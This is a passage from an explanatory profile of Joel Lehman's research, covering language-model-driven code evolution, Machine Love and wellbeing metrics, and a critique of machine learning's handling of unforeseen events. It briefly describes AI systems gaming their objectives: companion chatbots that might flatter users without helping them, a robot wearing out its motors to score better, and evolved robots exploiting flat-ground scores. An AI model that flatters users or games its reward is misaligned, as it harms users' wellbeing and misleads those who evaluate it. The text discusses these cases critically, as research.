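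In his interview with Qiu and Albrecht, Lehman compared the aim to the development of aircraft. Engineers took inspiration from birds, but they succeeded once they understood the principles of flight, and a jet can now carry loads that no bird could. He hoped that researchers would likewise find the principles behind evolution's creativity and build something more efficient. He thought it possible but unlikely that evolutionary algorithms would be the key to human-level AI, and said he had been sceptical of deep learning for too long.

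He also doubted that open-endedness was worth having for its own sake. A person could endlessly invent intricate new ways to move their left big toe without interesting anyone. In a paper he considered overlooked, he and Stanley had proposed looking for impressive results, meaning those where an observer can easily see how much effort went into the design, just as a backflip is much easier to appreciate than to perform.

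### Why a language model mutates code better

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues combined evolution with deep learning. Their method, ELM, uses a language model to make the mutations in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs.

Random mutation suits neural networks better than code, because a small change to a network's weights usually changes its behaviour a little, whereas a small change to a program often breaks it. Many improvements to code also need several changes at once, such as renaming a variable everywhere it occurs. If a random mutation had a 1 in 20 chance of getting each of five changes right, it would get all five right about once in 3.2 million attempts.

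Programmers often make coordinated changes to code. Sites such as GitHub store these changes as diffs, which record what changed in a file, along with a short message about the purpose. Alex Ray and Sam McCandlish had already trained language models on such records. Given a file and a message, these diff models predict the change a programmer would make.

Lehman and colleagues tested a diff model with 300 million parameters on a function that checks whether the sum of four bits is odd. They planted up to five bugs, four of them misnamed variables and the fifth a wrong number, and tested whether a single mutation could repair them all. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and none of 100,000 attempts fixed all five. The diff model could fix all five, and its performance dropped noticeably only when they added the wrong number.

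The comparison favored the diff model, which received the message "Fixed bugs" and could read a comment explaining what the function should do. Random mutation can't use this information. The mutation method tested was also simple, and Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that more sophisticated ones exist. The test shows that a language model can make several sensible changes together, but not how far ahead of the best genetic programming it is.

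### Evolving walking robots

The main experiment used Sodarace, a simulation in which the goal is to design two-dimensional robots, made of masses and springs, that travel as far as possible. A short Python program describes each robot. The diff model's training data included plenty of Python but no Sodarace programs.

For the evolutionary part, Lehman and colleagues chose MAP-Elites, a quality diversity algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune had published in 2015. It divides the possible solutions into a grid of niches and keeps the best solution found so far in each. Here the grid had 12 divisions each for height, width and mass, giving 1,728 niches. The search starts from one handwritten program and then repeats four steps:

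1. Choose an occupied niche at random and take its program.
2. Give the program to the diff model with one of three messages, such as "Small change to make_walker function", and apply the change that the model proposes.
3. Run the new program to build a robot, and measure how far the robot travels on flat ground.
4. Find the niche for the robot's height, width and mass. If the niche is empty, or its current robot travels less far, store the new program there. Otherwise discard it.

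Each run tried 1,024,000 changes, with three runs for each of four starting programs. Nearly all the starting programs led to an almost full grid. The search was slower when it started from a program that built a simple square, because it had to discover loops or repeated function calls before it could build heavy robots out of many squares. Lehman and colleagues then trained the diff model further on the changes that MAP-Elites had accepted. The improved model produced working programs more often, filled more niches and found better robots. In preliminary tests, however, further rounds of training brought diminishing returns, which may limit how far the process could improve itself.

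They next used the evolved programs as training data. Nine runs produced about 280,000 programs that reached at least half of the best known performance in their niche. Language models trained on this collection, or on a stricter selection of 95,000, could write new Sodarace programs about as varied and as good as the originals. Models with more than 85 million parameters did no better by these measures, and a model without previous training on code did worse.

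Finally, they used reinforcement learning to train the models to design a robot for a given terrain. Every set of terrains included a wall on the left and a wall on the right, plus either a tunnel or bumpy ground, so no single robot could do well on all of them. Training was unstable and some runs failed. The successful models usually converged on one design per terrain, such as a very short robot for the tunnel, and each design failed on the other terrains.

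These robots were mostly about as good as the best of 1,024 programs drawn from the evolved collection and tried on the same terrain, and sometimes better. With only three terrains per model, trying out stored robots would have worked nearly as well. Lehman and colleagues were more interested in an agent that invents things to suit its surroundings. They argue that algorithms such as POET eventually run out of novelty because their worlds are limited, whereas human inventions keep creating openings for others, as doors led to keys and keys to lock picks. Their experiment is still far from that kind of continuing invention, because it produced a model that invents robots for only a handful of fixed terrains.

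Two further results limit what the experiment shows. One starting program, based on a circle, produced some of the highest scores, but its robots relied on chaotic movements that seemed to work only on flat ground. Lehman and colleagues left these robots out of the training data because similar behaviour had harmed the later stages. High scores in the grid were therefore a poor guide to which robots would be useful elsewhere. A trained model's predictions of how well these unfamiliar robots would perform also had almost no correlation with the results (0.08, where 1 is perfect), so the model had learned much less about the physics than about the programs it was shown.

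### Later systems

Other researchers could use the idea without a special diff model. In the 2022 tests, general-purpose models available from OpenAI repaired the buggy functions at least as well as the diff model. Lehman later co-wrote *Language Model Crossover*, in which a language model takes several parent solutions and writes a similar new one. He also co-wrote *Quality-Diversity Through AI Feedback* (2024) with Stanley, Clune and others (ML Anthology, *Lehman, Joel*). In that paper, a language model both generates and judges the results, so the search can work on material such as stories, whose quality is hard to express as a formula.

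The best-known systems of this type came from Google DeepMind. In FunSearch (2023), a language model proposes changes to a short program, an automatic evaluator scores the resulting programs, and the model bases its next proposals on the better ones. FunSearch found new constructions for a mathematical problem about sets of points with no three in a line. AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the approach to larger programs and found more efficient ways to do certain calculations.

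Both divide the work much as ELM does, but the resemblance alone is not evidence that Lehman's paper influenced them, since combining the two techniques was a fairly natural step once language models could write code. The paper was known in the field, and *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (2024) and the survey *Evolutionary Computation in the Era of Large Language Model* (2024) cite it.

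Lehman later returned to open-endedness full-time. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes him as one of Stanley's first hires at Lila, a company building AI-run laboratories. In the article, he says that Uber and OpenAI treated open-endedness as "an interesting side quest", while Lila's aims match it unusually closely. His colleague Joel Simon is designing software that records a language model's earlier suggestions and prompts for ideas that differ from them, similar to how novelty search uses its archive.

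## Independent research: machine love, wellbeing and the unforeseen

After leaving OpenAI, Lehman took up a residency at Stochastic Labs. His biography there lists the intersections of machine learning with psychotherapy and with moral philosophy among his recent interests. He did much of the work for his 2023 paper *Machine Love* during the residency, and its title page gives his affiliation as the AI Objectives Institute. In an interview published by the podcast AXRP in January 2025, he told the host, Daniel Filan, that he was an independent researcher. A paper dated two days before the interview's publication lists his affiliation as Second Nature AI, but Filan had recorded the interview at a workshop, so the two descriptions may date from different times.

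He has since joined Stanley's team at Lila Sciences, though the date is unknown. Stanley began building the team in 2025, and by 10 September 2026 it had nine members and planned to release a set of papers that autumn.

### Engagement and flourishing

Recommendation systems learn from what people click on and how long they stay, assuming that people's choices show what they want. Economists call this revealed preference. *Machine Love* (Lehman, 2023) argues that the assumption fails once companies become good at designing things that people find hard to resist. If every choice revealed a true preference, addiction would be impossible by definition, and an app that kept someone scrolling all night would count as good for them.

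Lehman turned to the psychologist Abraham Maslow for a richer model of people. Maslow arranged human needs in a hierarchy, from food and shelter through safety, belonging and esteem to self-actualisation, which means realising one's potential. Lehman needs only a model in which people can choose badly, and he doesn't claim that the hierarchy is correct.

In his simulation, Maslow's Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid of 64 squares, some of which satisfy one of its five needs. The agent attends to its lowest unsatisfied need and goes to the most attractive square it remembers for that need. Each need ranges from 0 to 100 and falls by 1 each step, while a normal square restores 7 points per step, so an empty need fills in about 17 steps. Lehman then added squares for belonging that were more attractive than the normal ones but, in one version, restored only a quarter as much. An empty need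 takes 133 steps to fill on such a square. The agent's physical needs run out within 100 steps, so it has to break off to eat, and it seldom reaches esteem or self-actualisation.

Lehman measured flourishing as the average number of needs met. In the grid with the tempting squares, flourishing was significantly lower and engagement significantly higher. He also let an evolutionary algorithm redesign a grid that began without traps. Selecting for flourishing also raised engagement. Selecting for engagement raised both for a while, but then flourishing fell as the grid filled with attractive squares that hardly satisfied the agent.

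The agent cannot learn that a square disappoints it, so these outcomes follow almost directly from the rules. Lehman calls them intuitive given the assumptions. The simulation makes his argument precise but adds no evidence that people behave this way. The temporary rise is its most useful detail, because a company that checked both measures early would have seen them improve together and might have stopped checking.

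### Love as a skill

Lehman proposes love as the remedy, in a restricted sense taken from the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm. Fromm described love as a skill people can learn, that of supporting another person's growth. He divided it into care, responsibility (being able and ready to respond), respect for the other person's own way of growing, and knowledge of that person. A machine could act on these principles without feeling anything or pretending to. For instance, a social network could respond to loneliness by bringing lonely people together instead of offering them an artificial companion.

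Lehman tested whether a language model could apply the four principles in the gridworld. To test care, he had OpenAI's davinci-003 summarise a log of the agent's activities and then answer, as a thoughtful friend might, whether this person was growing and flourishing. It gave the expected answer in all 15 runs of each grid. The task was easy, however, because Lehman had labelled the tempting squares as browsing social media and the normal ones as meeting friends. A typical log from the bad grid consists of work, meals and repeated 280-minute sessions online.

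He also used the model's assessments to design new grids, which averaged 3.60 needs met, compared with 2.38 for grids designed for engagement. An appendix gives 3.40 for grids designed directly for flourishing, which would make the model's assessments a better target than the true measure. But the same appendix then explains why using those assessments could not match the results of direct optimisation. Because the two statements contradict each other, the comparison between 3.60 and 3.40 is best ignored.

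Some people do flourish on social media, and a model that relies on general opinion will misclassify them. To represent respect and responsibility, Lehman let the system ask users about their experience. A language model played two kinds of user, one who felt inadequate after browsing and one who had found a welcoming community there. The system that only read logs wrongly classified the contented users as not flourishing, while the system that talked to users first classified both kinds correctly every time. But the prompts had told the simulated users how they felt, and they reported it frankly. Lehman himself starts from the premise that people often don't understand themselves, so a real user absorbed in a feed may well say they are enjoying it even if they are not flourishing.

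The experiment on knowledge addresses that problem by looking for patterns a user may not see. It draws on attachment theory, which classifies people's behavior in close relationships as secure, anxious or avoidant. The model wrote diary entries about imaginary couples, and separate prompts were used to infer each partner's style from the diary. With at least four entries, and counting only predictions made with 95% confidence, the system made no mistakes about couples in which both partners were secure or one was anxious and the other avoidant. When an insecure person had a secure partner, it usually classified both as secure. In a final simulation, users who received this feedback found a secure partner sooner. Here too the benefit came from the simulation's rules, under which correct feedback raised a user's "self-awareness" and made unsuitable partners less attractive.

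No human took part in any of these experiments, and Lehman names studies with people as an important next step. The experiments show that a language model from 2022 could apply ideas from psychology to short, stylised texts. That part of his case is easy to accept now that models are far more capable. Tests with simulated users cannot show whether a system built this way would help anyone.

### Who decides what is good for someone

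Lehman expected readers to object to the word "love". He replies that he doesn't want machines to imitate affection or displace human relationships, that reimagining a vague concept in a new medium has helped fields such as artificial life, and that readers can ignore the word and keep the proposal. The last reply is the strongest, but it also suggests that he didn't need the word, which invites the misunderstanding he wants to avoid. In the paper's transcripts, the model writes that it is sorry to hear how a simulated user feels. Lehman points this out and wants later versions to be able to control it.

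Paternalism is a harder problem. A system that promotes people's growth needs some idea of what growth is, and may press it on people who disagree. Lehman proposes that the system keep checking whether it is having the effect the user wants, and that users be able to opt out or choose another version, with many versions suited to different cultures. A system could also apply several conceptions of love at once, acting where they agree and avoiding anything deeply harmful according to any one of them. This resembles the approach in his work with Ecoffet on moral uncertainty.

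People can opt out of a system they dislike, but that option gives them little protection once a system has changed what they like, and Lehman's hopes depend on systems that change people. He discussed this problem with Filan, using the example of a project based on Goodreads, a website where readers rate and review books. Its records can cover years of one person's reading, and the reviews sometimes describe how a book affected the reader. Lehman wanted to build a recommender that contributes to a reader's development instead of predicting the next rating. In early work he ranked books by the share of reviewers who said the book had changed their lives. Self-help authors such as Tony Robbins ranked highest.

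Those books may change some lives, but Lehman suspected that many reviewers were reporting the excitement of a new idea. His measure had the same weakness as engagement, since it recorded how readers felt at the time. He suggested that a recommender could describe how a book might affect a reader and leave the choice to them, or take instructions from a reader who wants to be able to appreciate *Ulysses* one day. That works for people who already know how they want to change, but he didn't know whose preferences should decide for everyone else. For example, he wanted to be an astronaut as a child, and he imagined that his younger self would find his present life boring. He credited Micah Carroll, a researcher at UC Berkeley, with work on this problem.

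### Wants, needs and measures

Much AI safety research asks how to make a system do what people want. In the interview, Lehman worried that success at this could still go badly, because markets are better at supplying what people want than what they need. Filan objected that people also want to understand the world and have meaningful relationships. Lehman agreed, but said that people lose these things gradually, in exchange for convenience, and that willpower is a poor defence against systems optimised to overcome it. In his words, "some part of society is reward-hacking the other half of society". He mentioned companion chatbots such as Replika, which might learn to say whatever makes a user feel good without helping them meet anyone.

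Lehman and Amanda Ngo, a former product manager at the AI company Elicit, responded in *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing*, an essay in the online magazine The Gradient. They accept that philosophers and psychologists have no agreed theory of wellbeing, but argue that AI developers can proceed without one because there is wide agreement on many ingredients of wellbeing, such as supportive relationships and meaningful work.

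Most of their proposals concern measurement. To find out whether a product respects autonomy, for example, they would examine it at four levels. Benchmarks would test whether the model can recognise a user's skill level, and whether it asks helpful questions or just gives answers. Surveys would show how people use the product, for instance whether they practise social skills with it or become attached to a simulated person, and whether they feel more able to achieve their goals. Training is harder, because the usual method rewards responses that people prefer at the time, and nobody can wait decades to see how a response affected someone's life. Lehman and Ngo suggest using short-term signs that predict long-term wellbeing, along with the judgement of counsellors and therapists.

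A programme of measurement is surprising from a co-author of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, and Lehman and Ngo acknowledge the book's argument in their essay. They want many imperfect measures, open to revision, and don't want developers to optimise any of them directly. But they also want wellbeing benchmarks because competition over benchmarks drives research, and a benchmark that companies compete on is a target. In *AI Wellbeing Dashboard*, Ngo later proposed a public ranking of AI applications by their reported effects on users' wellbeing, which would create the same pressure. Using several measures makes gaming harder but doesn't remove the incentive. Their better argument is that companies already optimise for engagement and profit, and a flawed measure of wellbeing may still be an improvement on those.

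### Language models as judges of interest

Lehman also used language models' knowledge of human judgement in open-ended search. An algorithm that invents its own tasks can choose those on which the agent is making progress, but these can include endless trivial variations, such as collecting two pieces of wood, then three, then four. OMNI, a method he developed with Jenny Zhang, Stanley and Clune, uses a language model to pick out the learnable tasks a person would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. In a simplified game world resembling *Minecraft*, agents trained this way learned more tasks than agents trained on tasks chosen at random or by learning progress alone.

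This makes the old dispute about behaviour measures in novelty search less pressing, because the experimenter no longer has to define which differences are worthwhile. It also ties the search to opinions in the model's training data, which may be least reliable about ideas nobody has had yet. Besides the paper on AI feedback, ML Anthology lists one from 2024 in which a quality diversity algorithm learns from human feedback what counts as different.

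### Planning for the unforeseen

In 2025 Lehman co-wrote a long critique of his own field. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists two other papers from that year, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* and *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*.

*Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* (Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine learning deals with risk but largely ignores Knightian uncertainty, which an intelligent agent in the real world constantly faces. The economist Frank Knight distinguished the two in 1921. Risk is uncertainty that people can measure, as with dice, while Knightian uncertainty covers events to which nobody can sensibly attach a probability, often because nobody has thought of them.

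They give the example of a neural network that has learned to identify edible mushrooms from their size and thickness. If it encounters a new species whose measurements fall among those of edible ones, it will probably classify it as edible, whereas a sensible mushroom picker would leave it alone because it is new. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs solves only part of the problem, since the right response to something unfamiliar depends on the situation.

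They trace the neglect to the mathematics of reinforcement learning. In its standard form, an agent acts in a fixed environment and maximises the expected value of

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where each R is the reward at one step and γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. If γ is 0.99, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about one 23,000th of its size, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. Training also usually consists of separate episodes. A robot may learn to finish faster by wearing out its motors, because each new episode begins with fresh ones. And training a single agent conceals the danger of deploying many copies, as when hundreds of self-driving cars meet the same strange weather and all fail on the same day.

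Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions, but Lehman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to specify in advance how the world might vary. They call this approach "anticipate-and-train". Evolution, by contrast, produces many different organisms, each a kind of bet on the future, and those unsuited to what happens die out. Organisms also create surprises for one another. Lehman and colleagues argue that this process produces creatures such as the zebra mussel, which thrived in the Great Lakes after travelling from Europe in ships' ballast tanks. They suggest keeping many solutions to the same problem and discarding those that fail on unusual cases. They don't recommend ordinary evolutionary algorithms, because most of these quickly converge on one kind of solution.

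The zebra mussel, like the Picbreeder skull, was chosen as an example after it had succeeded, which leaves out the species that died in the ballast tanks. Life has survived for billions of years through a process in which nearly all lineages die out, but a car company cannot sacrifice its customers in this way. It could let designs fail in simulation instead, but the surprises would then come from a simulator designed by people or language models, and they would still have to anticipate much of what could go wrong.

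A more obvious objection is that language models are useful in many situations their makers never foresaw. Lehman and colleagues answer that very broad training data leaves fewer situations that are new to the models, and that the remaining failures are the interesting ones. They cite ARC, a set of visual puzzles designed to require new skills, which language models had failed "until recently". The exception was o3, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, the method Lehman and colleagues criticize.

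Self-driving, their other main example, has also advanced. They wrote that transferring a self-driving system from the US to the UK without further training seemed exceedingly ambitious. Wayve, a British company, took its system from the UK to the US. According to EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI*, performance in the US lagged at first, improved fivefold after 100 hours of American data, and matched the British level after 500. This supports Lehman and colleagues, since a British driver visiting the US doesn't need 500 hours to adapt. Later results are less favourable to them. Wayve (2025) described one model driving in 90 cities, with no earlier data from 14% of them. By 2026, its investor Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan reported that Wayve had driven in more than 500 cities without local training, and credited training data from over 70 countries.

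So anticipating situations and training for them, on a large enough scale, has achieved much of what they thought it would struggle to do. They could reasonably reply that after 70 countries, another city is hardly an unknown unknown. But that reply exposes a weakness in the thesis, because if every situation a system handles counts as foreseen, no success can count against it.

Some researchers have tried to model the unforeseen mathematically. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent choosing between two levers. At every step, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each lever's chance of a reward, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The agent compares the worst cases and picks the second lever, even if the first has been giving more rewards. This models Knightian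 uncertainty formally, but the designer still supplies the ranges. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) goes further by letting an agent come across states it did not know existed. The agent assigns these states neutral starting values, which would give the mushroom picker no reason to be careful.

Lehman and colleagues concede that the problem may be impossible to formalize, but one of their suggestions could at least make it testable. They propose feeding language models text in the order people wrote it, so that competing models encounter new events and fashions as they arrive and the less adaptable ones drop out. The cut-off date would then determine what counts as unforeseen before anyone knew which models would cope.
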